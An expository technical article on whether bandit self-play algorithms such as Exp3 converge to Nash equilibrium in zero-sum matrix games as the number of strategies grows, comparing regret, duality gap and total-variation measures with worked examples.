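# Whether bandit-based self-play converges to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games as the number of pure strategies grows

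## Zero-sum matrix games, bandit feedback and self-play

In a zero-sum matrix game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The two players each choose an option from a finite list and reveal their choices simultaneously, and a table called the payoff matrix determines how much each wins or loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the central theorem about these games, which is that each player has an optimal way to play. A computer can find it if the table is known. The problem is harder when neither player has seen the table and each must learn over many rounds, mostly from the payoffs they receive. This is a version of the bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best by playing them. The question is whether two identical learners of this kind end up playing optimally, and how long they need when there are very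 many options.

### Payoffs, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Write A for the payoff matrix, and A(i, j) for the amount the column player pays the row player when one picks row i and the other picks column j. A single row or column is a pure strategy, and K is the number of pure strategies each player has. In rock-paper-scissors K is 3, and the row player's payoffs are these:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
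|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Any fixed choice here loses to an opponent who can predict it, so players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the row player uses mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the row player's expected payoff u(x, y) is the sum of x(i) · A(i, j) · y(j) over all cells (i, j).

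If the row player announces a strategy x first and the column player responds with the y that minimizes u(x, y), the most the row player can guarantee is the maximum over x of the minimum over y of u(x, y). If the column player announces first, the row player gets the minimum over y of the maximum over x. The order matters with pure strategies, since whoever announces first in rock-paper-scissors loses 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that with mixed strategies the two quantities are equal, and their common value is called the value of the game, V. In *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) point out the surprising consequence that knowing your opponent's mixed strategy in advance gives you no advantage if that strategy is optimal.

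A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies (p, q) from which neither player gains by deviating alone, that is, u(x, q) ≤ u(p, q) ≤ u(p, y) for every x and y. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which p achieves the row player's maximum and q achieves the column player's minimum, so finding an equilibrium is the same task as finding optimal play.

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities a, b and c, an opponent who always plays paper earns a − c on average, one who always plays scissors earns b − a, and one who always plays rock earns c − b. These payoffs add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless a, b and c are equal.

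Some games, though not rock-paper-scissors, have a pure equilibrium, in which each player always plays the same pure strategy. It corresponds to a matrix entry that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row.

### How the number of strategies becomes exponential

A pure strategy can be a complete plan rather than a single move. A player who makes n yes-or-no choices has K = 2^n plans, one for each string of n bits, which is 256 for n = 8 and just over a million for n = 20. If players can also react to what they observe, a plan has to specify an action after every possible history, and the number of plans can grow doubly exponentially. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, use games that have short descriptions but huge matrices. In one example, the first player picks a string of n bits and the second wins only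 by guessing it exactly. The rules fit in a diagram whose size grows in proportion to n, yet at equilibrium both players have to spread their probability over all 2^n strings.

Two other games on bit strings have the opposite character, with a huge matrix and a very simple equilibrium. In BIGGERNUMBER each player picks a string of n bits, read as a binary number, and the larger number wins 1 from the smaller. Equal numbers draw. For n = 2 the matrix is:

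| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In DIAGONAL the string with more 1-bits wins, wherever those bits stand, and strings with equally many draw:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) adopted these versions as test problems for learning algorithms. Zhang and Sandholm's main bigger-number game pays 2 instead of 1 when the numbers differ by exactly one. This bonus makes it best to overbid the opponent's top number by one, so a method that keeps adding best responses has to move up through the numbers one at a time. Lin dropped the bonus, which gives the game that Zhang and Sandholm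 call "weak". DIAGONAL comes from *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (Lehre and Lin, 2024), where the first player's string represents a design, the second's represents a test, and the design passes if it has at least as many 1-bits as the test. The first player therefore wins ties in the original game. An all-ones design passes every test, so it forms an equilibrium with any reply.

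With draws added, each game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose the all-ones string. Both games are symmetric, so their value is 0. If a player puts total probability s on strings other than all-ones, an opponent who always plays all-ones wins s per round on average, so s must be 0 in any optimal strategy.

For n = 2, the matrices differ only in the two cells where 01 meets 10, but the games differ more as n grows. BIGGERNUMBER gives each of the K = 2^n strings its own rank. DIAGONAL has only n + 1 ranks because all strings with the same number of 1-bits are interchangeable. At n = 7, 70 of the 128 strings have three or four 1-bits. This affects how easy it is to identify the best string early in learning. Against an opponent who picks strings uniformly at random, as bandit algorithms usually do at first, all-ones earns on average 2/K more per round than the next best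 string in BIGGERNUMBER and (n + 1)/K more in DIAGONAL. At n = 7, those margins are about 0.016 and 0.063, on payoffs from −1 to 1.

### Known and unknown matrices

If the matrix is known, linear programming solves the game. The row player chooses probabilities x(1), …, x(K) to maximize a guaranteed payoff v, subject to x earning an expected payoff of at least v against every column. The objective and constraints are linear. The column player's problem is the dual of this program, so by the duality theorem both have the same optimal value, V.

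Algorithms solve such linear programs in time polynomial in K. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, traces this back to Khachiyan's result on the ellipsoid method, for which the number of arithmetic operations also grows with the number of bits needed to encode the data. In November 2026 OpenAI removed that dependence, but this makes little difference for matrices whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. Neither result helps when K is large. If K = 2^n, time polynomial in K is exponential in n, and the matrix alone has 4^n entries, which is 65,536 for n = 8 and about a trillion for n = 20.

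Anyone who knows the rule "the larger number wins" can solve the game without a linear program. Methods that treat the strategies as K unrelated labels, as the standard bandit algorithms do, require exponential work.

When the matrix is unknown, the linear program cannot be set up, and players have to learn the entries from play, at one payoff per round. The payoff is usually noisy, so a single visit to a cell does not determine its entry. A player also cannot work through the K² cells in order, because the opponent chooses the column. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the practical example of intrusion detection, where an attacker and a defender each choose among several methods and neither initially knows the probability of detection for any pair. Trying a method to learn how well it works may also mean losing that round.

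### One round of bandit self-play

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest form of the protocol in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*. Round t goes as follows.

1. The row player settles on a mixed strategy for the round, using only its own past moves and payoffs. The column player does the same.
2. Each player draws one pure strategy from its distribution, independently of the other. Call the draws i and j.
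3. A random payoff r arrives whose expected value is A(i, j). The row player receives it as a gain and the column player as a loss.
4. Both players update their strategies, and round t + 1 begins.

Under bandit feedback, a player learns only the payoff of the move it played, not what its other moves would have earned. Much of the theory of learning in games instead assumes gradient feedback, also called full-information feedback, in which a player sees the expected payoff of each of its K strategies against the opponent's current mixed strategy.

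In self-play, both players run the same learning algorithm. For the row player, the game is then like choosing among K slot machines whose payouts keep changing, because the column player is learning too. Self-play is a special case that is easier in one respect, since the opponent has the same limitations and does not already know the matrix. Ito and colleagues count no-regret learning of this general kind among the foundations of superhuman poker programs, though nearly all the work on speeding it up assumes gradient feedback.

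### Whether players see each other's moves

In the protocol above, neither player observes the other's moves. Such learning is called uncoupled, meaning that each player learns only from its own payoffs, without communication. Ito and colleagues remark that the players need not even know that an opponent exists. Uncoupled learning is hard to define precisely. Each player's payoffs depend on the other's moves, so two algorithms could technically pass bits to each other through odd choices of strategy, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) concede in *The Harder Path*.

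In the richer setting, both players observe the action pair (i, j) as well as the payoff. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, list cases where this is realistic: companies can see a competitor's price, and a defender may be able to see which targets an attacker probed. Both actions are also observable whenever one program controls both sides and can record their moves.

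Rock-paper-scissors shows why it helps to see the opponent's moves. Suppose the column player has already reached equilibrium and plays each move a third of the time. Each of the row player's moves then wins, draws and loses equally often, for an average payoff of 0. A row player who sees only payoffs can learn nothing more about the matrix, however long the game goes on, but one who also sees the opponent's moves can sort the payoffs by cell and estimate all nine entries. Fiegel and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that, in some games, one player's good play deprives the other of information.

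Papers differ on whether "bandit feedback" includes the opponent's move. O'Donoghue and colleagues include it, while Ito and colleagues leave it out. Lin's summary of earlier algorithms lists matrix-UCB and Lin's own COEBL as needing only the obtained reward. Matrix-UCB keeps an optimistic estimate of every matrix entry and plays the equilibrium strategy of that estimate, and COEBL is a variant that adds random noise to the estimates. But both algorithms count how often each pair (i, j) has come up, so the player must also see the opponent's move j. Exp3, the classic bandit algorithm, which weights each strategy exponentially by its estimated total payoff, does need only the player's own rewards.

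### Average strategy and last iterate

"The players reach equilibrium" can refer to their last iterates or their average strategies. A player's last iterate is the mixed strategy they use in the latest round. Their average strategy is the mean of their mixed strategies over all rounds so far.

Players' average strategies can converge to equilibrium even when the strategies they play each round do not. If both players of rock-paper-scissors play rock in the first round, paper in the second, scissors in the third, and keep rotating, each player's average strategy after every third round is exactly one third on each move, which is the equilibrium. Yet an opponent who knew the pattern would win every round. Fiegel and colleagues describe a milder form of this as normal for standard bandit methods, where the strategies in play generally do not settle down and the user takes the average at the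 end. Averaging takes little computation when a strategy is a list of K probabilities, but it is not clear how to average strategies represented by a neural network.

Last-iterate convergence is therefore usually the stronger requirement. Hait and colleagues also consider two other notions. Random-iterate convergence requires the distance from equilibrium, averaged over all rounds so far, to go to zero, so occasional rounds can still be far from equilibrium. Best-iterate convergence requires only that some round so far came close to equilibrium, and the players may be unable to tell which one.

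In games with a pure equilibrium, the average strategy can also lag behind the last iterate. If a player of BIGGERNUMBER plays uniformly at random for 1,000 rounds and then all-ones for 2,000, the last iterate is the equilibrium strategy, but the average still has almost a third of its weight on losing strings. It would take many more rounds of all-ones to make that weight small.

### The parts of the question

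To ask whether bandit self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, one must specify whether the average strategy or the last iterate should converge, whether the players see each other's moves, and which measure to use. Regret compares what a player earned with a benchmark. The duality gap is the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to each other. Total-variation distance measures how far the strategy probabilities are from their equilibrium values.

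The remaining question is how the number of rounds grows with K. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm for players who see each other's moves. The duality gap of its last iterate falls to ε, and stays at or below it, after about K/ε² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For players who do not see each other's moves, the guarantee in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) works out to about K/ε⁵ rounds, which is a thousand times as many at ε = 0.1. Both papers prove convergence for every K, and both bounds on the number of rounds double with each bit added to the strategy strings.

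A theorem that proves convergence for fixed K as the number of rounds goes to infinity can thus hold for an algorithm that appears not to converge in any experiment of fixed length. Lin's self-play simulations stopped at 3,000 rounds, and none of the algorithms tested reached the equilibrium of BIGGERNUMBER or DIAGONAL when n was 5 or more. The simulations were too short to distinguish an algorithm that never reaches equilibrium from one that needs 300,000 rounds.

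## What regret, the duality gap and total-variation distance each measure

Papers on bandit self-play report five quantities: external regret, Nash regret, the duality gap, total-variation (TV) distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A pair of strategies can score perfectly on one measure and almost as badly as possible on another, so whether an algorithm "converges" can depend on the measure used.

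### Two benchmarks for regret

Suppose the players use mixed strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t, for T rounds. External regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play:

R(row) = max over x of E[Σ u(x, yₜ)] − E[Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)]

R(column) = E[Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ u(xₜ, y)]

The sums run over all T rounds, and E is the expectation over the players' random draws and the payoff noise. An algorithm is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than T, so that its regret per round goes to zero.

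Nash regret uses the value of the game, V, as the benchmark:

N(row) = T · V − E[Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)]

A player's Nash regret is never larger than its external regret. The equilibrium strategy earns at least V per round against any opponent, so the best fixed strategy earns at least T · V in total. O'Donoghue and colleagues trace this observation to James Hannan's 1957 work. Proving that external regret is small therefore proves that Nash regret is small, but the converse fails.

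*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out that Nash regret can also be negative when the opponent plays badly. The column player's Nash regret is E[Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)] − T · V, which is the negative of the row player's, so the two players' Nash regrets always add up to zero, however well or badly they play.

Low regret of either kind for one player does not show that the player is near equilibrium. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The best reply is rock, which earns an average of 0.4 per round, and Exp3 moves towards playing it every time. Its external regret per round then approaches 0 and its Nash regret per round approaches −0.4. But a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who switches to paper.

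### The duality gap and its link to external regret

The duality gap of a pair of strategies is

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

Adding and subtracting u(x, y) splits the duality gap into the most the row player could gain by deviating and the most the column player could gain. Neither part can be negative, so if the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, which is the definition of an ε-equilibrium. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) gives this short proof. Conversely, an ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε because each player may have up to ε to gain, as *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes.

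Adding and subtracting V gives a different split, which *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) uses:

gap(x, y) = [max over x′ of u(x′, y) − V] + [V − min over y′ of u(x, y′)]

The left bracket depends only on the column player's strategy, and the right bracket only on the row player's. Each bracket is the extra payoff, relative to the value of the game, that an opponent who knows that strategy could get by playing a best response.

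The gap has an exact relation to external regret. If we add R(row) and R(column), the term for what the players actually earned cancels, which leaves

R(row) + R(column) = max over x of E[Σ u(x, yₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ u(xₜ, y)]

Expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The total that a fixed x earns against y₁, …, y_T is therefore T times what it earns against their average. Write x̄ and ȳ for the expected average strategies, that is, the averages over all rounds and over all the ways the randomness could have turned out. Then

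R(row) + R(column) = T · gap(x̄, ȳ)

Ito and colleagues give this identity as the reason no-regret learning leads to equilibrium. If both players' external regret per round goes to zero, the duality gap of their average strategies does too, at the same rate. Bandit algorithms usually guarantee regret that grows in proportion to √T, in which case cutting the gap to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

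In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player who always chooses rock has no external regret. The opponent loses 0.4 per round but could have won 1 per round with paper, so its regret is 1.4. The duality gap equals the sum of these regrets, 1.4, because the best reply to the opponent earns 0.4 and the best reply to rock earns 1.

The identity applies to strategies averaged over many possible runs, which can have a smaller duality gap than the average strategies in any single run. Suppose each player of rock-paper-scissors picks a move at random before the first round and then repeats it forever. Over many runs, each player's expected average strategy is one third on each move, so the gap of the expected averages is 0. But in every individual run the gap is 2, because each player's move is predictable. A stricter definition of external regret avoids this by putting the maximum inside the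 expectation, so that the best fixed strategy is chosen separately for each run. The same derivation then gives the expected gap of each run's average strategies.

### Nash regret in self-play

In a symmetric game, the players choose from the same pure strategies and swapping roles reverses the payoff, so A(i, j) = −A(j, i). If both players use the same mixed strategy x, the row player's expected payoff u(x, x) equals its own negative, so it is 0, which is also the value of the game. Both players therefore earn the equilibrium payoff even if x is not an equilibrium strategy.

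In BIGGERNUMBER with n = 4, each player has K = 16 pure strategies. If both choose uniformly at random, each wins as often as it loses, so expected Nash regret is 0 in every round. At equilibrium both would always play 1111, but here each plays it only one time in 16, so each player's TV distance from equilibrium is 15/16 = 0.9375, and the two distances sum to 1.875 out of a possible 2. Either player could switch to 1111 and win 15 rounds out of 16 on average, so the duality gap is also 1.875.

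Here are the values for this pair and three others when the players keep the same strategies throughout:

| Row player | Column player | Row player's Nash regret per round | Duality gap (= summed external regret per round) | Summed TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 0 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Always 0000 | Always 0000 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 1111 | Uniform | −0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
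| Always 1111 | Always 1111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nash regret is the same for the worst pair in the table as for the equilibrium.

The problem remains even when the two players' strategies differ in a given round. If both run the same algorithm in a symmetric game with symmetric noise, swapping the players leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. Their expected payoffs are therefore equal, and because they sum to zero, both are zero. Expected Nash regret in self-play is thus exactly 0 from the first round for any algorithm, including one that never learns. All the games in Lin's experiments are symmetric.

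For self-play, O'Donoghue and colleagues instead plot *absolute* regret, the sum of |V − u(xₜ, yₜ)| over all rounds. This prevents one player's wins from cancelling later losses. They describe it as only a loose measure of distance from equilibrium. For example, the uniform pair in BIGGERNUMBER is not an equilibrium, but its absolute regret is also 0. A bound on absolute regret, such as the one for matrix-UCB in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), is therefore not enough to prove that self-play converges.

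Lin's formula uses the received payoff rₜ instead of the expected payoff u(xₜ, yₜ). It detects the uniform pair, because most individual rounds have a winner, but it still misses two players who both always choose 0000. Lin's payoffs also include Gaussian noise with variance 1. With this noise included, the formula would add about 0.8 per round even at equilibrium, so the sublinear curves Lin reports were presumably computed without it.

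Nash regret is much more informative when the opponent knows the matrix and the learner's current mixed strategy, and always plays a best response. The learner's Nash regret in each round is then V − min over y of u(xₜ, y), which is the learner's share of the duality gap. O'Donoghue and colleagues also run this test. But this opponent plays different moves than a self-play opponent would, so the learner may learn different strategies.

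### Regret against a strategic opponent

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, argue that Nash regret is the better measure when the opponent cares about its own payoff. In their example, a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent whose only aim is to cause external regret. The opponent plays rock about a third of the time, paper about two thirds, and never scissors. Paper and scissors then each earn the learner almost exactly 1/3 per round. Shifting the opponent's probabilities by 1/(16√T) makes one of these two moves slightly better, but the learner can't reliably tell which in T rounds, so its external regret is at least √T/128.

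The opponent loses heavily by doing this. Any learner whose external regret is at most T/10 earns at least T/3 − T/10 = 7T/30 in this match. At T = 10,000, the opponent forces the learner's external regret to be at least 0.78 but loses at least 2,333 to such a learner. A self-interested opponent would not do this, so Maiti and colleagues conclude that external regret misrepresents what the two players want. They add that the benchmark for external regret shifts with the behaviour of an adaptive opponent, while V stays fixed.

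They also prove a lower bound on external regret that does not hold for Nash regret. In any 2 × 2 game whose only equilibrium mixes both strategies, some opponent can force external regret of order √T even on a learner who knows the whole matrix, because the regret comes from the opponent's unpredictability. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves that Nash regret can grow far more slowly, as a power of log T, for every finite matrix when players observe each other's moves.

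External regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy, is arguably useful even against arbitrary opponents. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) calls it a much stronger criterion than Nash regret, because it forces the learner to exploit a weak opponent, whereas low Nash regret only requires the learner not to be exploited.

The case for external regret is stronger in self-play, because the identity turns the two players' external regrets directly into a duality gap. Nash regrets can't be converted this way because they always cancel. This is why the average strategies of two adversarial bandits approach equilibrium, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) states for Exp3 and similar methods. Self-play also rules out the self-sacrificing opponent of Maiti and colleagues, because if both players' external regret grows more slowly than T, so does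 each player's Nash regret, and neither can be losing 7/30 per round. Their argument is a good reason to judge a single player by Nash regret in a contest with a rival, but it does not apply to whether two copies of an algorithm find the equilibrium.

### TV distance and KL divergence

For two probability distributions a and b over the same pure strategies,

TV(a, b) = ½ · Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

KL(a, b) = Σ a(i) · ln(a(i) / b(i))

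TV distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Lin adds both players' distances from equilibrium, so the total ranges from 0 to 2.

KL divergence works well for rock-paper-scissors, where it is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, for each player. But it is infinite whenever a player gives positive probability to a strategy that has probability zero at equilibrium, because the formula then divides by zero. For example, a player of BIGGERNUMBER who chooses all-ones 99.9% of the time has a TV distance of only 0.001 from equilibrium but an infinite KL divergence. Lin therefore uses KL for rock-paper-scissors and TV for BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL. A small KL divergence guarantees a small TV distance, by Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2).

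When K is large, TV distance barely changes during early progress. With 256 strings, a uniform player chooses all-ones with probability 1/256, so its TV distance is 0.996. If learning makes all-ones ten times as likely, the TV distance only falls to 0.961, which looks like no progress on a graph scaled from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the arguments in KL would make the change visible. KL from the equilibrium to the player's strategy is ln(1/x(i)), where i is the all-ones string, and it would fall from 5.5 to 3.2. A TV curve that stays near its maximum for a whole experiment is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is not learning.

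TV distance is also misleading if a game has several equilibria and the experimenter measures the distance to only one. In the original DIAGONAL game, which has no draws, all-ones paired with any reply is an equilibrium, so the second player could have a TV distance of 1 from the all-ones string while the duality gap is 0.

### When a small gap means a small distance

A pair of strategies close to equilibrium in total-variation (TV) distance always has a small duality gap. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, shifting an amount s of the opponent's probability changes any strategy's expected payoff by at most 2s. The gap is therefore at most twice the sum of the two players' TV distances from equilibrium, which Ito and colleagues prove in an equivalent form.

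Conversely, in any fixed game, if the duality gap goes to zero, so does the distance to the nearest equilibrium. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) derives this for a broader class of games from the fact that the gap is continuous and is zero only at equilibria. An algorithm that eventually converges by one measure therefore also converges by the other, though the number of rounds it needs can differ greatly between the two.

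In a game with a strict pure equilibrium, the duality gap and the total-variation distance stay close. A pure equilibrium (i\*, j\*) is strict if either player would lose by switching alone to any other pure strategy. Let d be the smallest such loss, and let x and y be any mixed strategies for the two players.

1. The players could deviate to i\* and j\*, so gap(x, y) ≥ u(i\*, y) − u(x, j\*).
2. Every other pure strategy costs its user at least d, so u(i\*, y) ≥ V + d · (1 − y(j\*)) and u(x, j\*) ≤ V − d · (1 − x(i\*)).
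3. Therefore gap(x, y) ≥ d · [(1 − x(i\*)) + (1 − y(j\*))], and the square bracket is the summed TV distance.

Therefore, the summed TV distance is at most the gap divided by d. Ito and colleagues use the same inequality to show that the most frequent moves in self-play eventually identify the equilibrium.

In BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL, all-ones beats every other string by exactly 1, so d = 1 and step 2 is an equality. All-ones is also always a best reply, so step 1 is an equality too. The TV distance therefore equals the gap, which is why the last two columns of the table above match. This equality also means that the sum of the two players' external regrets is the expected number of times they have chosen a string other than all-ones.

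Ito and colleagues give a 2 × 2 game in which the gap and the distance come apart, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3ε |
| Row 2 | 1 − ε | 2ε |

The only equilibrium has the row player choosing row 1 with probability 1 − 3ε and the column player choosing column 2 with probability 1 − ε. The value is 3ε(1 − ε). Now suppose the column player is at equilibrium but the row player always chooses row 2. The row player's TV distance from equilibrium is 1 − 3ε, which is nearly the maximum. The column player's best reply is column 2, which holds the row player to 2ε. This is ε(1 − 3ε) below the value, and that difference is the whole duality gap. For ε = 0.01, the TV distance is 0.97 and the gap is 0.0097 points per round.

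For every matrix game there is a constant c > 0 such that

gap(x, y) ≥ c × (distance from (x, y) to the nearest equilibrium)

for all x and y. Ito and colleagues take its existence from a theorem in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020). In their 2 × 2 game, c = ε is the best possible constant for summed TV distance as long as ε is at most 1/4. They state the same value for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the TV distance and so needs c = ε/2, but the factor of two makes no difference to their argument.

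The constant c matters because most guarantees concern the gap. Guaranteeing a TV distance of at most 0.1 requires a gap of at most 0.001 in a game with c = 0.01, compared with 0.1 in a game with c = 1. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, reaching the smaller gap takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024) show in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* that c can be arbitrarily close to 0 even with three strategies per player. They measure distance as the straight-line distance between probability vectors. Their example is a matrix with γ, 2γ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where γ is tiny. If one player always uses the first strategy and the other always uses the third, the gap is only γ, although both are far from equilibrium. Since 2^−L takes only about L bits to write, c can be exponentially small in the length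 of the game's description.

Such games are sensitive to small changes in their payoffs, however. Anagnostides and Sandholm add a small independent Gaussian perturbation to every entry of an arbitrary matrix and prove that, with high probability, c is then at least polynomial in the size of the perturbation and 1/K. This is reassuring when the number of strategies K is fixed, but with K = 2^n it still allows c to shrink exponentially in n. In BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL, c is 1 for summed TV distance at every n, even without perturbation, so a mismatch between gap and distance cannot explain any slow convergence to equilibrium in those two games.

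## Proofs for bandit algorithms in self-play: Exp3 and Tsallis-INF

The duality gap of the expected average strategies equals the summed external regret divided by the number of rounds T, so an ordinary regret bound is enough to prove that these strategies converge. The time needed depends on how regret grows with T and the number of strategies K. Exp3 is the classic algorithm with such a bound. Tsallis-INF has a slightly better one, and in games whose only equilibrium is pure, it also has a guarantee for the last iterate. Both algorithms are uncoupled. The proofs assume that every payoff a player receives, including any noise, lies in a known range, here −1 to 1.

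### How Exp3 works

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed Exp3 for a gambler choosing among K slot machines whose payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round. The name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Exp3 requires payoffs between 0 and 1, so a player who receives r between −1 and 1 first converts it to g = (r + 1)/2. Each strategy i has a weight w(i) that starts at 1. The exploration rate γ is between 0 and 1 and stays fixed. Each round has four steps.

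1. Set the probability of each strategy to p(i) = (1 − γ) · w(i)/W + γ/K, where W is the sum of all the weights.
2. Draw a strategy from these probabilities, play it and receive the payoff g.
3. Estimate the payoff of the strategy played as g/p(i), and the payoff of every other strategy as 0.
4. Multiply the weight of the strategy played by exp(γ/K · g/p(i)), and leave the other weights alone.

Step 3 is called importance weighting. Dividing by p(i) exactly compensates for recording a payoff of 0 for strategies the player did not try. For example, if a player uses a strategy in one round out of 1,000 and its payoff is 0.5, the estimate is 500 in that round and 0 in the other 999, which averages to 0.5. The estimates are therefore correct on average for all K strategies, even though the player sees only one payoff per round. However, they are extremely noisy for strategies the player rarely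 uses.

The term γ/K in step 1 is forced exploration. It gives every strategy some chance of being played, so the player does not abandon a good strategy after a few bad early payoffs. It also caps the estimates at K/γ, so no single round can multiply a weight by more than e.

Forced exploration also limits how close the last iterate can get to a pure equilibrium. Even if all the weight is on the equilibrium strategy, the player still chooses a different one with probability γ(1 − 1/K), which is the iterate's total-variation (TV) distance from equilibrium.

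### The regret bound

Auer and colleagues prove that the external regret of Exp3, for payoffs between 0 and 1, is at most

(e − 1) · γ · T + (K ln K)/γ

The proof tracks the total weight W. In each round, W grows by a factor that depends on the payoff the player earned. W is also at least as large as the weight of the best strategy, which is the exponential of γ/K times that strategy's estimated total payoff. Taking logarithms gives an inequality between what the player earned and what the best strategy would have earned. The ln K appears because the best strategy starts with 1/K of the total weight. The K in front of it comes from the step size γ/K, which has to be small because the estimates can be as large as K/γ.

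A large γ wastes rounds on exploration, and a small γ slows learning. The best compromise is γ = min{1, √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T))}, which gives regret of at most 2.63√(TK ln K). For payoffs between −1 and 1, the range is twice as wide, so the bound doubles to about 5.2√(TK ln K).

This choice of γ is large unless T is much larger than K. With 256 strategies and 3,000 rounds, γ is 0.52, so more than half of moves are uniformly random and the TV distance from a pure equilibrium cannot fall below 0.52. With a million rounds, γ is 0.029. The formula requires knowing T in advance, but the variant Exp3.1 avoids this by restarting with a smaller γ whenever the estimated payoffs exceed the guess used to set γ.

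The proof covers payoffs that an adversary fixes before play begins. In self-play, the opponent's moves depend on earlier rounds. Auer and colleagues state that all their results still hold in that case, and leave the "easy but lengthy" check to the reader.

### Convergence of the average strategies

Suppose both players run Exp3, each with K strategies. Adding their regret bounds and dividing by T gives

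gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ 2 · 5.2√(TK ln K) / T ≈ 10.5√(K ln K / T)

For any fixed K the right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, which proves convergence. Solving for T shows that the gap is at most ε after about 110 · K ln K / ε² rounds. Without the constant and the logarithm, this is K/ε². For a gap of 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2, the numbers are:

| Bits n | Strategies K | K/ε² | Rounds that the Exp3 bound requires |
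|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 2.6 × 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

The last column gives the number of rounds after which the proof guarantees a gap of 0.1. Exp3 may reach that gap much sooner in a particular game. Both columns grow by a factor of about a thousand for every ten additional bits, and this growth is what matters for large n.

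The guarantee covers expected averages, and a single run can be worse. Auer and colleagues point out that the importance-weighted estimates vary so much that the regret in one run might be as large as T^(3/4). They fix this with a variant called Exp3.P, which adds a bonus to the estimates of strategies that the player rarely tries. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret in a single run is of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)). If two copies play each other without payoff noise, the duality gap of the frequencies with which they actually played each strategy therefore also shrinks in proportion to √(K/T), up to logarithmic factors, in almost every run.

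None of this shows that the strategies in the latest round approach equilibrium.

### The worst-case limit

Ito and colleagues state in their 2025 paper on self-play that the rate √(K/T) cannot be improved in the worst case, even in zero-sum games. They attribute this to *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization*, a 1999 paper by Philip Klein and Neal Young. However, the main theorem in the full version of that paper is about algorithms that solve linear programs by repeatedly calling an exact optimisation routine. For zero-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a value well away from both ends, it gives a lower bound of order log K / ε² on the number of calls, as long as K is large enough compared with 1/ε. This bound grows much more slowly with K than K/ε² does.

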